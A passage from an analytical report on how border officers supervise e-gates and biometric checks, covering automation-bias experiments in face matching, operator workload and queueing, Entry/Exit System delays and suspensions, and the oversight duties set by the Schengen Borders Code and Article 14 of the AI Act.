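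The 39-point fall in the third experiment is uncertain because it rests on only 30 judgements, as each student saw just one mismatching pair with a wrong label in the last round. The analysis also found no significant difference there between the effects on matching and mismatching pairs. The general influence of the labels is much better established, because it appeared in all three experiments and the researchers rotated the labels across students, so the same faces appeared with different labels.

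The second experiment also shows how hard it is to review a refusal. When a pair was labelled "different", students judged 70 per cent of the true mismatches to be different people, but also 34 per cent of the true matches. They were therefore only about twice as likely to agree with the label when it was right as when it was wrong. An operator who compares the two pictures after a refusal and agrees that they look different may add little to the machine's verdict.

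#### Why people follow the label

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that participants might focus on the labels and look less carefully at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers in Maryland, who rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that they were different people to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown "same person" and the other half "different people", so half of them saw a wrong label.

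The labels shifted the ratings by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to one person. This helped volunteers when the label was correct and misled them when it was wrong, but it did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. It seems that they still looked at the faces and that the label changed how much similarity they required before answering "same".

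Volunteers who believed a person had made the earlier decision followed it as much as those who believed a computer had, even though they reported less trust in people's ability to identify faces. So if the first officer tells a colleague at the second-line check that the traveller is probably an impostor, the colleague's agreement is not an independent opinion. Something similar may have happened in Cluj-Napoca, where the officers held on to their first suspicion of the twin.

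#### Newer experiments

Later experiments mostly confirm the influence of the machine's verdict. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that this influence grew when the people pictured wore surgical masks, which make matching harder.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw the verdict of a simulated algorithm and answered again. They knew the algorithm was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its verdicts improved average accuracy, most when participants had seen the faces for two seconds. When the algorithm was wrong, participants' accuracy fell at all three viewing times.

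Each participant judged every pair twice, so difficult faces alone cannot explain the change. The effect of time pressure is less certain than the effect of the verdict. An earlier experiment by the same researchers showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. They suspect the earlier task was too easy.

In the 2026 experiments by Kokje and colleagues, participants saw the verdicts of a real algorithm that was about 93 per cent accurate. In one experiment, 94 students performed about 19 per cent better with correct verdicts than with wrong ones. In another, with 75 people, performance was 29 per cent lower with wrong verdicts. These differences may overstate the verdicts' influence. The wrong verdicts were the algorithm's own mistakes, and algorithms tend to err on face pairs that people also find hard, so participants might have done badly on those pairs without any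 verdict.

That overlap is also a problem at a gate, because the few impostors the machine accepts are likely to resemble the passport's owner closely, and the operator is most likely to miss those same impostors. The Sydney officers' 14 per cent miss rate was measured with ordinary lookalikes, so it may be too low for impostors who have already passed the gate.

People also do badly when a machine offers several possible matches, as it may when officers search for a second identity. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave passport officers lists of faces that software had selected as similar to an applicant's photograph. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, yet they made errors on about half of the test lists and did no better than untrained students. The task differs from the one-to-one comparison at a gate,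 but the study shows that daily use of face recognition software does not by itself make people good at reviewing its results.

### Too much trust and too little

The tendency to follow a wrong verdict is an example of automation bias. People can also make the opposite error and reject a correct verdict. In the second experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, students overruled 15 per cent of the correct "same" labels and 30 per cent of the correct "different" labels.

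People make mistakes even with a perfect algorithm's help. Mueller and colleagues told participants in London that their algorithm had been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time on earlier pairs, and it made no mistakes in the experiment. Participants could have scored 100 per cent by copying its answers, but none did. Their paper also reviews earlier work by Carragher and Hancock, which found that most people improved with an accurate algorithm's help, but that the average team of person and algorithm did far worse than the algorithm alone.

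Participants in the London study were nevertheless biased towards answering "match" when the algorithm gave only a verdict. About 90 per cent of the pairs were matches, and the bias appeared within the first 40 pairs. It even affected the answers participants gave before they saw the verdict on a pair. The bias was smaller when the algorithm gave a similarity score instead, because participants could see which cases were close to the threshold. People can therefore ignore correct advice about individual faces and still learn to expect a match.

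People rely less on a machine that is often wrong. According to Kokje and colleagues, Carragher and Hancock found that people relied more on an accurate algorithm than on an inaccurate one, even without being told how accurate each was. In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, students who had seen two rounds without a wrong label were more easily misled than the first group, who had seen wrong labels from the start and had been told to ignore them. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the earlier errors from that of the instructions.

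A warning about accuracy has a weaker effect. Kokje and colleagues told students that an algorithm was 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy, but used the same algorithm each time. Performance did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. People seem to learn how far to trust a machine more from watching it than from reading an accuracy figure, although the experiments did not compare the two directly.

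None of these experiments took place at a border, and none used alarms as unreliable as a spoof detector's. The least accurate labels in Fysh and Bindemann's work were right three times out of five. In the earlier example with US figures, only one spoof alarm in 4,800 was real. An officer who has seen hundreds of false alarms is right to think that the next one is probably false too, but may then stop checking. If a careful inspection found 95 per cent of artefacts, but officers inspected only one alarm in five and let the other travellers through, they would find 19 per cent of the artefacts that set off an alarm.

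An officer can easily make both mistakes on the same shift. Nearly every traveller whom the gate accepts is honest, and so is nearly every traveller who sets off the spoof detector. The officer therefore learns from experience to trust the machine when the gate opens and to doubt it when an alarm sounds. Both habits are usually right, but they are wrong for the rare traveller who is trying to deceive the system.

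### From the laboratory to the border

Officers at a border meet the traveller in person, but this may not make them better judges than students looking at a screen. The Sydney officers had live people in front of them and still accepted 14 per cent of the wrong photographs. *Face masks and fake masks* (2024) cites four other studies in which people were poor at matching a live stranger to a photograph. And at an e-gate, the operator may be looking mainly at two pictures on a monitor.

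A border officer can use evidence that the experiments deliberately removed. The students in Sydney did not know whether their cards would bring up the right photograph, so they had no reason to look nervous, and the officers had only ten seconds to see the photograph. At a manual desk, an officer can examine the passport, ask about an earlier journey or call a colleague. The 14 per cent figure covers only the comparison of faces. How much the other evidence helps depends on whether an officer is suspicious enough to look for it, and a traveller who seems to match his photograph gives little reason for suspicion.

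Motivation could also make a difference, because an officer who admits an impostor may endanger others, whereas a student in an experiment loses nothing by missing a mismatch. Mueller and colleagues think security staff might show less bias towards "match" for this reason, and they call for a study with police and Border Force officers. It is also conceivable that border officers show more bias, since they work under pressure to keep queues moving. The Sydney officers took their time and were still no more accurate overall than students, which suggests that effort alone is not enough.

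Real officers also rarely find out whether they were right. A colleague may tell them the result when they send a traveller to the second line, but they hear nothing about an impostor they let through unless the police later catch him. They therefore sometimes learn that they were too suspicious, but almost never that they were too trusting. White and colleagues think this lack of feedback may explain why accuracy did not improve with years of service. People recognise their friends without effort, so officers may not realise how hard it is to identify strangers.

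Feedback can improve face matching, but the gains in the experiments that White and colleagues cite were modest. A border authority also could not provide enough feedback from real cases. The US audit found only 39 impostors at airports in more than two years, so most officers would have had none of their own to learn from. Feedback on ordinary travellers alone might do harm, because officers would learn thousands of times in a row that "same" was the right answer.

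### Telling a fault from spoofing

Participants in the experiments described here judged whether two faces matched or whether a photograph was a morph. None had to explain why a machine had raised an alarm. The closest equivalent is the "unresolved" label in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, which stood for an exception at an e-gate. In the first experiment, students correctly judged 76 per cent of the matching pairs and 63 per cent of the mismatching pairs with this label. But they didn't have to consider whether bad light, an old photograph or a disguise had left the case unresolved, and they couldn't ask for another picture.

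An officer who can match faces perfectly may still be unable to tell a fault from spoofing. If a traveller matches her passport photograph but her fingerprint scan sets off an alarm, her face does not explain the alarm. The officer has to find the cause from other evidence, and the face-matching experiments do not measure how well officers use that evidence.

To measure this skill, researchers would have to give officers real exceptions with known causes, including worn fingers, faulty sensors and artefacts, and let them choose between a retry, another machine, an inspection and a referral. They would also have to count how often officers treat a fault as deception separately from how often they treat deception as a fault, because a single accuracy score would combine the two errors. In a test with 999 faults and one fake fingerprint, an officer who always assumed a fault would be right 99.9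 per cent of the time but would miss the only case of spoofing.

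## How exceptions, queues and outages affect attention

Participants in the face-matching experiments compared one pair of faces at a time and had no other tasks. An operator at a row of e-gates must also watch a queue, answer alerts and direct colleagues, and travellers keep arriving whether or not the operator is ready.

At a manual desk, the officer sets the pace, and each traveller waits for a decision before crossing. At e-gates, travellers cross unless a gate stays shut or the operator steps in. The operator watches the gates instead of checking each traveller, and is interrupted whenever a gate hands over an exception, while the other gates keep opening. If seven gates each take 20 seconds per traveller and the operator spends one minute on someone refused at one of them, the other six admit 18 people unwatched.

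### How many gates one operator can watch

Frontex advises that one operator should monitor no more than seven e-gates on arrivals or ten on departures. When travellers arrive without a break, the operator should watch for no longer than 30 minutes at a time, and may swap tasks with the assisting personnel every 20 to 30 minutes. Longer periods are acceptable if traffic is moderate or the flight schedule creates pauses.

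The limits on gates come from experience. In field tests with arriving travellers, one border guard could typically supervise three to ten gates. Frontex explains that people can concentrate on only a few things at once, so a guard must supervise fewer gates when the gates need more attention. How much they need depends on how good the face recognition and spoof detection are, how busy the gates are, how often the operator has to redirect travellers, and how much information the screen shows. Frontex gives no measurements to support the 30-minute limit.

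In 2015, each operator supervised three gates in France and the Netherlands, four to six in Germany, five in the UK, six in Spain, seven in Portugal and five to ten in Finland. The average was about five, which Frontex suggests could be the most effective number, although the average reflects only what border authorities chose. One country gave its operators fewer gates at peak hours and more at quiet times, which fits the reasoning about attention better than any fixed number does.

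None of this shows how many gates an operator can watch without missing impostors. Frontex does not report how often the guards in the field tests missed one, and impostors are too rare for routine work to provide the answer. At the US rate of one detected impostor in 435,000 travellers, an operator watching seven busy gates, which admit 1,260 travellers an hour, would encounter one in about 345 hours. If a border authority doubled the number of gates per operator and detection got worse, it might not notice for years. The limits probably reflect how many gates officers could manage before exceptions piled up.

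BODEGA, an EU-funded project on human performance in border control, studied officers' working conditions more directly. It ran for three years, until October 2018, with 16 partners from seven EU countries. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a summary on the EU's research portal CORDIS, the project made recommendations on shift work, motivation, equipment and how managers should introduce new technology to their teams. The partners meant these recommendations to complement Frontex's guidelines, and expected separate studies of each type of border to lead to further improvements.

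CORDIS gives no figures for how attention changes during a shift or with the number of gates. The partners describe their measures as inexpensive and say they do not require questioning the development of the process. The measures may make supervising gates more bearable, but they do not show whether an officer watching seven gates catches fewer impostors than an officer at a desk.

### A worked example

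The amount of attention left for watching depends heavily on the exception rate. The following example makes three assumptions:

- One operator supervises seven gates in constant use.
- Each gate takes 20 seconds per traveller.
- Each exception takes one minute of an assisting officer's time.

The gates then handle 1,260 travellers an hour. If 10 per cent of them become exceptions, those exceptions create 126 minutes of work every hour, which is more than two officers can do. At 3 per cent, the work falls to about 38 minutes, which one officer can manage.

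The travellers' waiting time does not rise in proportion to the exception rate. If exceptions occur at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait for a single officer:

Average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average time per exception

Here ρ is the share of the officer's time that exceptions take up. As ρ approaches 1, the officer has hardly any slack to recover from a run of difficult cases, and the wait grows very quickly.

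| Exception rate | Officer work per hour | Average wait for one officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 3% | 38 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 4% | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 4.5% | 57 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 5% | 63 minutes | keeps growing |
| 10% | 126 minutes | keeps growing |

Raising the exception rate from 3 to 4.5 per cent makes the wait ten times as long. At 5 per cent, the highest false rejection rate that Frontex recommends for faces, one assisting officer cannot keep up with seven full gates, even if nothing else goes wrong. With three gates per operator, as in France and the Netherlands in 2015, a 10 per cent exception rate would create 54 minutes of work an hour, which one officer could just about handle.

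Exceptions also take up the operator's time, because the operator has to decide on each one even when a colleague deals with the traveller. If each decision takes 15 seconds, a 10 per cent exception rate takes up about 32 minutes of every hour and leaves the operator 1.5 seconds for each traveller the gates accept. At a 3 per cent rate, the operator has 2.5 seconds. The Sydney passport officers had ten seconds for each photograph and still accepted 14 per cent of those that showed the wrong person.

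The assumed one minute is more than enough for simple problems, such as a badly placed passport, but too short for an interview or a new set of fingerprints. If the average were two minutes, even a 3 per cent exception rate would create 76 minutes of work an hour. Travellers also arrive in bursts when several flights land together, so peak waits would be longer than the table suggests. The example shows how little time the operator has to notice impostors, but not how many the operator would miss.

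### Longer checks under the Entry/Exit System

The EES has added to this workload since October 2025 by making each check longer. The airline association IATA says that a standard passport check used to take 20 to 25 seconds and now takes about 90, according to Інше ТВ's *Від завтра правила в'їзду до ЄС стануть суворішими* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Euronews. On 10 April 2026, the day the system became fully operational, the Commission said that registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System* reports. Both figures may be right, since registration may be only part of the check.

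ACI EUROPE, which represents airports, had earlier reported that processing times had risen by as much as 70 per cent, according to International Airport Review's *Review of Schengen Entry Exit System urgently needed*. IATA's figures imply a much larger increase, but ACI EUROPE's figure dates from the phased start, when officers did not yet have to register everyone.

Longer checks have led to queues at Brussels Airport. The airport said that processing times for arriving visa passengers had become two to three times as long in the morning peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport to get extra passport checkpoints to reduce waiting times*. Some travellers who used to go through the e-gates also had to join the queues for staffed desks. At the end of September 2026, some passengers reportedly waited up to five hours.

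A spokesperson for the Belgian interior minister said that police fully staffed all 12 arrival desks, but that the airport's infrastructure could process only 500 to 600 passengers an hour on flights from outside the Schengen area. On busy days, nearly 3,500 of these passengers arrived between 6 and 10 a.m., according to the UA.News article *Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas*, which cites Politico.

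These figures fit the length of the check. Twelve desks can process 480 people an hour at 90 seconds each, or about 620 at 70 seconds. On the minister's figures, between 1,100 and 1,500 passengers would still be queueing at 10 o'clock, and clearing them would take another two to three hours. A five-hour wait would require a worse disruption, such as several large flights landing together or a failure at the desks. The eight extra desks that the airport planned to open in December would raise capacity to between 830 and 1,000 an hour if police could staff them all.

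Airports and airlines blame other problems besides the length of the check. *Disruption risks mounting with full Schengen Entry-Exit System rollout* (2026), a joint statement by the airline association A4E and ACI EUROPE, lists persistent shortages of border officers, technical and maintenance problems with kiosks, limited use of automated gates and doubts about the reliability of the central IT system. Rzeczpospolita's *Unijne przepisy powodują zapychanie lotnisk* reports that in October the two associations were still making most of these complaints and said that the queues added to border officers' workload.

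Airlines and airports also asked the EU to end duplicate verification and prevent duplicate traveller profiles, as Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* reports. A duplicate profile can take up officers' time twice. One officer may have to enrol a returning visitor again, and another may later have to sort out the two files when a gate cannot match the traveller to a single file, as happened to the traveller at Schiphol.

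#### How long travellers waited

The longest waits were not typical. Abta, a British travel association, surveyed more than 2,000 people and found that 46 per cent of those heading to Europe had already used the EES. Biometric Update reports that half of these had waited less than 30 minutes at the border and 87 per cent less than an hour. The trade bodies said that queues routinely exceeded two hours and could reach five at peak times. The two accounts are compatible because most people do not travel when and where queues are longest, although officers who work the morning shift face the peak every day.

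Waits grew at some large airports. The Financial Times and the analytics company Qsensor found that the average wait in Frankfurt reached 120 minutes in July 2026, up from 60 a year earlier, while Munich's rose from 31 to 60, according to Інше ТВ. At Schiphol the maximum wait rose from 80 minutes to two hours, as IamExpat's *EU plans digital passport app to speed up checks at Dutch airports* also reports.

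The causes of the long waits remain in dispute. A Commission spokesperson said in June that they were mostly due to factors that existed before the EES, such as the concentration of flights in certain slots. The associations replied that airlines fix their schedules a year ahead, so the peaks were no surprise (ACI EUROPE's *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* (2026)). Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the Commission is answerable for the system, and airlines and airports want permission to suspend parts of it. The cause makes little difference to the officer, because longer checks do the most damage when many flights land together.

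### The security case and the refusal figures

Governments accepted longer checks in return for knowing better who is in the Schengen area. On the system's first anniversary, Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs and migration, said it shows who enters the EU, when and where, and who leaves (ABC Color, *El sistema de control de fronteras de la UE deniega 80.000 entradas*, 2026). The Commission also credits it with systematically detecting overstayers and document and identity fraud. Even the associations that complain about the queues acknowledge that it has strengthened border security.

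The Commission has supported this case with running totals. The figures in the table come from PubAffairs Bruxelles for April, The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) for August, and UA.News and ABC Color for October.

| Date in 2026 | Entries and exits | Refusals of entry | People considered a security threat | Crossings per refusal |
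|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | over 52 million | over 27,000 | almost 700 | 1,900 |
| August | over 160 million | over 50,000 | over 1,500 | 3,200 |
| October | nearly 230 million | about 80,000 | about 2,000 | 2,900 |

Subtracting each row from the next gives about one refusal per 4,700 crossings between April and August, when many airports were suspending biometric capture, and one per 2,300 between August and October. This is weak evidence that officers caught more people once they had to check more fully, because the totals are rounded and do not agree well with the 66 million crossings that officials reported for the first six months. Summer tourists may also give officers fewer grounds for refusal than autumn travellers do. Officers refuse most people over documents or visas, which they would check even without biometrics.

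The number of people considered a threat grew by about seven per million crossings in both periods, so it does not follow the same pattern. Neither series shows how many refusals depended on a fingerprint or a face, so it is unknown how much a suspension weakens security.

### Suspending biometric capture to shorten queues

Countries could suspend biometric registration for up to six hours at a time, and renew the suspension if necessary (eu-LISA, 2025). This power, including its extension, expired on 6 September 2026. Until April, countries could also suspend the whole system.

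In March, border authorities at most airports were suspending all or part of the EES process during travel peaks, according to A4E. Antena 3's *Se anunță cozi uriașe la frontierele UE* reports that the summer measure was meant for exceptional circumstances, but some airports used it whenever too many passengers arrived. Waits still reached five hours in July, according to ACI EUROPE and the airline associations, which asked for permission to suspend the whole system and go back to stamping passports.

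The September deadline changed less than the rules suggested. Early reports that day put the average wait at 13 minutes, though queues reached two and a half hours in Prague (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*). LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers* reported that the software still did not work at Dover, the Eurotunnel terminal or St Pancras station in London. It also said that border officials in Greece appeared to have unofficially exempted British passengers to avoid queues, and that LBC's sources expected the exemptions to continue.

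About a week later, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reported that EU officials had informally allowed countries to put off full implementation indefinitely, although Brussels had insisted there would be no extension. By October, Biometric Update listed France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece, Malta, Portugal and Switzerland among those allowed to suspend biometric registration.

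Yet the trade bodies were still asking the EU to "restore" this power and make it permanent. Informal permission may do little for an airport if the national police do not act on it, and airlines cannot plan around it. Belgium was on the list, but passengers in Brussels still waited up to five hours.

In November, Tourism Manifesto, an alliance of more than 80 travel organisations, wrote that long queues had appeared at many airports since September and that some passengers had to stay on their aircraft until the terminal had room (Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*). Only two countries had introduced the app that lets travellers register some of their data in advance, the same number as in March. Brunner had called on governments to eliminate the queues by Christmas, but in early December the travel sector still called the waits "unacceptable", according to Cudahy's *EES waits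 at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (2026). Invertour's *Alarma encendida por deficiencias en el sistema biométrico de entrada en Europa* says that strict enforcement is expected from January 2027, but gives no source.

These suspensions are the best-documented effect of queues on oversight. Border authorities dropped a check because they could not carry it out fast enough. Officers had less evidence to work with, but their attention did not lapse.

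Suspending biometric collection could improve officers' attention in the short term, because officers who don't have to help travellers with the fingerprint scanner have more time to check the passport and the face. But a visitor who crosses without giving biometrics still has to enrol on a later trip, so a suspension in July postpones some of the work until the next busy period.

### Queue pressure and the officer's judgement

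A long queue may also make individual officers less careful, though this is harder to establish. Sending a traveller to the second line takes time and may annoy the people waiting behind, so an officer under pressure might accept a less similar face. In Copenhagen, the airport company's wish for shorter queues affected the gates' match threshold, and officers may shift their own criterion in the same way without anyone deciding on it.

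The experiment on time pressure by Hua and colleagues supports part of this argument, suggesting that an operator with 1.5 seconds per traveller may rely heavily on the gate's result. But the participants were not tired officers facing a queue, and they had nothing to gain from answering "same".

Interruptions could do a different kind of harm, because an operator who returns to the screen after dealing with a stiff finger or a lost parent may have missed a dozen crossings or forgotten which traveller in the queue looked odd. This is plausible, but neither Frontex nor BODEGA's summary measures it. Too few interruptions could also be a problem. An operator watching ten reliable gates may see nothing unusual for hours, and people find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never happens. The best exception rate for attention may be low but not zero.

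A border authority could check these ideas with covert tests like CBP's. It would need to send testers at busy and quiet hours, to operators with few and many gates, and at the beginning and end of a 30-minute spell. If operators missed more testers at busy times, that would be evidence that queues reduce vigilance.

### When every gate fails at once

On the evening of 7 May 2024, e-gates at airports across the UK stopped working for about four hours, and officers had to check passengers by hand. The Home Office blamed a network problem. It said there was no sign of malicious cyber activity and that border security was never compromised.

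When every gate in the country refuses everyone, the difficulty for officers is having enough capacity to check all the travellers. They do not have to work out whether dry skin or a fake fingerprint caused each refusal.

If the seven gates from the worked example fail at full flow, and the operator and one assisting officer each take 25 seconds to check a passport, they can process 288 people an hour while 1,260 arrive. After an hour, more than 970 people are waiting. Matching the gates' normal output would take nine officers, each with a desk, or 32 if each check took 90 seconds.

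In 2015, Frontex expected the need for a full fallback to decline as the technology matured, then rise again once automation became the main method of checking travellers, because there would no longer be enough officers or desks to check everyone by hand. A border authority that saves money by replacing desks with gates is therefore less able to cope when the gates fail. Frontex suggests moving staff from elsewhere or paying for backup servers and network connections. However, officers from elsewhere take time to arrive, and a backup helps only if the same fault does not disable it.

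The Home Office could know that its officers had checked everyone, but not how many impostors they had missed. An outage removes the gate's face comparison, so tired officers must compare hundreds of faces themselves while the queue grows. A manual check by an unhurried officer might be no worse than an automated one, since automated comparison also makes mistakes and a wrong acceptance can mislead the operator, but few officers have enough time during an outage. They may plausibly miss more impostors then, but no count from the UK outage shows that they did.

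Long reliance on gates might also leave officers out of practice. This may matter little for comparing faces, since the Sydney officers' accuracy did not improve with years of service. But an officer who spends most shifts behind a monitor has fewer chances to use other skills, such as examining a passport page for forgery and questioning its holder.

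## What the law requires of the supervising officer

A long queue alone does not allow an officer to check people less carefully. *Regulation (EU) 2016/399* (2016), known as the Schengen Borders Code, allows relaxed checks only when unforeseeable events cause excessive waits and the border post has exhausted its resources of staff, facilities and organisation. The border guard in command makes that decision, and officers must still enter each traveller's data in the EES. An ordinary summer peak would be hard to describe as unforeseeable. Separate rules allowed the EES suspensions.

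The Code already applies at every external Schengen border. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 adds more detailed rules on human oversight, but these don't apply until December 2027 and may not cover every e-gate.

### Supervision under the Schengen Borders Code

Regulation 2017/2225 added Articles 8a and 8b to the Code. Article 8a governs kiosks where travellers enter data for their EES file, and Article 8b governs kiosks and e-gates that carry out the border check itself. Under both, a border guard must supervise the machines and is responsible for detecting "any inappropriate, fraudulent or abnormal use".

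The Code does not define "fraudulent" or "abnormal" use. Fraudulent use must include spoofing and travelling on someone else's passport, but abnormal use could also include an honest traveller laying the passport the wrong way up. The officer has to notice both, and neither article explains how to tell them apart. The articles also don't limit the number of machines one guard may supervise, so Frontex's limit of seven gates on arrivals is only advice. A recital to the 2017 regulation, which EU Monitor reproduces, says that border guards should receive the results of automated checks so that they can take appropriate decisions, and that supervision should prevent fraud.

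A first-time visitor always meets a border guard after using the kiosk. The guard must verify that she is holding the passport she used there and that her face matches the image the kiosk took. If she does not need a visa, the guard must also compare her fingerprints with those from the kiosk. If the kiosk could not collect all the data, the guard collects the rest. So when the kiosk rejects her fingerprints, she goes to the guard for another attempt, without anyone determining why they were rejected.

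When a returning visitor uses an e-gate, a border guard monitors the results and either authorises the crossing or refers the visitor for further checks. The guard must refer the visitor if the results call their identity into question, if an entry condition is not met, or "in the case of doubt". The guard may also refer the visitor for any other reason, including a suspicion that the automated results do not support.

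In law, the guard authorises the crossing and the gate only carries it out. The Code also requires officers to decide each case individually. It does not specify how much attention an authorisation needs, but an officer supervising seven busy gates has roughly three seconds per traveller, which is very little for an individual decision.

Compulsory referral also limits the operator's freedom to overrule a refusal. In Copenhagen, Sandra sometimes opened a gate after comparing the two pictures on her screen. Article 8b requires a border guard to carry out further checks if a gate's result casts doubt on an EES traveller's identity, so comparing the pictures on screen is probably not enough. The article does not cover EU citizens and leaves their use of e-gates to each country. An officer who doubts an EU citizen's identity must verify at least one of the biometric identifiers in the passport.

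### Travellers who cannot give fingerprints

Visitors whom the EES has to register must provide biometric data to enter. Officers must generally turn away someone who refuses to give fingerprints, but not someone who is unable to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017), which established the EES, exempts children under 12 and people who physically cannot give fingerprints. For both groups, officers mark the fingerprint field "not applicable". These rules, in Article 17, concern visitors who do not need a visa; officers check visa holders' fingerprints against a separate visa database.

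A traveller who temporarily cannot give fingerprints, for example because of a bandaged hand, must instead give them when leaving or at the next entry. The officer records the problem and may ask for an explanation. Every country must also have procedures that protect people's dignity when their fingerprints are difficult to capture.

These rules require the officer to work out why a fingerprint scan failed. A traveller whose fingerprints have permanently worn away is exempt. If cold weather has cracked the traveller's skin, the impossibility is temporary. If the scanner is dirty, fingerprinting is not physically impossible, and the officer should take the prints on a working machine. Article 17 does not say how many attempts the officer should make or what evidence of impossibility to accept. A traveller whose permanent wear is mistaken for a temporary problem will face more failed scans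 on later trips. If the officer mistakes a temporary problem for permanent wear, the file will lack fingerprints that the traveller could have given.

An exemption also makes it harder to find a second identity. The EES Regulation lets officers search the whole database with fingerprints, alone or combined with a facial image, but not with a facial image alone. If the fingerprints are unusable, officers search by details such as name, nationality and passport number, which would not find an earlier file under a different name and passport. Someone concealing their identity could benefit from this gap. The law does not permit officers to close it by refusing everyone without usable fingerprints, which would shut out many honest older travellers.

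### The legal effect of a failed match

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 444/2009* (2009), which amended the rules for passports that EU countries issue, provides that a failed biometric match "in itself" does not affect a passport's validity for crossing the external border. If an e-gate fails to match a traveller with the photograph on the chip of a French passport, the officer may not declare the passport invalid for that reason alone. But someone other than the owner can present a valid passport, so the officer must still find out whether the traveller is its owner.

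The holidaymaker cannot rely on this rule because her passport comes from outside the EU, but she has a different protection once she has an EES file. If her face does not match the file, officers must verify her fingerprints, and if her fingerprints do not match, they must verify her face. This works better than repeating the failed check, because the bright window that spoils a photograph does not affect a fingerprint scan. If verification fails, officers may search the whole database to find out whether she has a file under another identity, but the rules do not treat a failure at any of these steps as proof of deception.

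The table sets out what follows from several common failures.

| Failure | Next step in law | Conclusion that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The kiosk cannot collect fingerprints | An officer tries to take them or applies the exemption | The traveller altered or hid them |
| The face does not match the EES file | An officer verifies the fingerprints | The traveller is someone else |
| The gate cannot complete the certificate check | An officer takes over | Someone forged the chip |
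| The file shows no exit | The traveller may produce evidence of having left | The traveller overstayed |

An automated check can be stricter than a manual one, as with chip certificates. EES travellers may use a kiosk or e-gate for the full border check only if it can confirm the chip's data with a complete chain of valid certificates. An officer at a desk is required to check the chip only if valid certificates are available. A missing certificate can therefore prevent an honest visitor from using the gate, but it is not a reason to refuse entry.

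Neither regulation has a rule for spoof alarms. An alarm would justify a referral, since doubt is enough for one. But the Code allows officers to refuse entry only with a written decision that gives precise reasons based on the entry conditions. The traveller may appeal, although the refusal takes effect at once. The Code sets no standard of proof for the decision, but almost all spoof alarms are likely to be false, so an officer whose only evidence was the alarm would struggle to give a precise reason.

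Officers must also respect travellers' dignity during second-line checks, act proportionately and not discriminate, including by age or disability. If the detector raises more false alarms for older people, officers who treat each spoof alarm as an accusation may discriminate by age. Visitors from outside the EU are entitled to written information about the purpose and procedure of a second-line check, and may ask for the officers' names or service numbers.

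#### Gaps in the travel record

The law lets officers infer more from a missing exit record than from a failed match. If a visitor's permitted stay has expired and the file shows no exit, officers may presume that the visitor overstayed. The visitor can rebut this with any credible evidence, such as transport tickets or proof of having been elsewhere. A database fault can therefore force an honest visitor to prove her movements months later, as Jojo Moyes had to at Marseille.

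For 180 days after the EES started, officers had to check passport stamps as well as the database when they counted a visitor's days. This rule still applied when officers stopped Michelle O'Gorman at Faro on 28 March 2026, 167 days after the start. If, as she says, they refused to listen to her, they may have broken the rule as well as ignoring useful evidence.

The EES Regulation has a better remedy for outages. If the central system fails, border posts must store the data in the national interface or locally and send them later. If they can't do either, officers record the crossing by hand, without biometrics, and stamp the passport. The file must show that the data came from a fall-back procedure and that the biometrics are missing. If the post followed this procedure, the next officer can see that a technical fault caused the gap.

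Travellers can also ask the authorities to correct their files. FRA's *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights* notes that these rights to information and correction make the system more reliable. Correcting a file helps the traveller and removes an error that would mislead the next officer.

### The five oversight duties in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the oversight rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The article is mainly a design rule, although people often describe it as a set of duties for the supervising officer. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must supply a system that enables the officer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider may build the necessary measures into the machine or specify measures for the border authority to carry out.

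The officer must first be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, faults and unexpected performance. At a border, this would include knowing that sunlight can spoil face images, or that a detector may perform differently after a change of scanner. Monitoring also requires a record of alarms at each machine, since an officer who sees one alarm at a time cannot tell that one kiosk has raised ten times as many as the kiosk next to it.

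The second requirement is that the system enable officers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which is known as automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this, because people in the face-matching experiments followed labels even when they were trying to ignore them. A border authority could therefore satisfy the wording by giving its officers a lesson on automation bias, without reducing the bias. Article 14 also mentions only excessive trust. The other four requirements only indirectly cover the opposite problem, in which an officer has learned to dismiss spoof alarms.

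Officers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. They cannot do this if a gate shows "Failed" for both an altered chip and a missing certificate, or if a spoof alarm comes without a score.

Fourth, the officer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or not use the system at all. The officer needs this power over acceptances as well as refusals. The AI Act does not remove the limits in the Borders Code, so an officer who overrides a refusal must still carry out the further checks the Code requires.

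Finally, the officer must be able to intervene in the system or stop it in a safe state. The officers in Copenhagen who switched off malfunctioning gates already had this power. It helps most when a technical fault affects everyone. Stopping a row of gates because of one doubtful fingerprint would delay hundreds of people without showing why the fingerprint was doubtful.

#### The two-person rule

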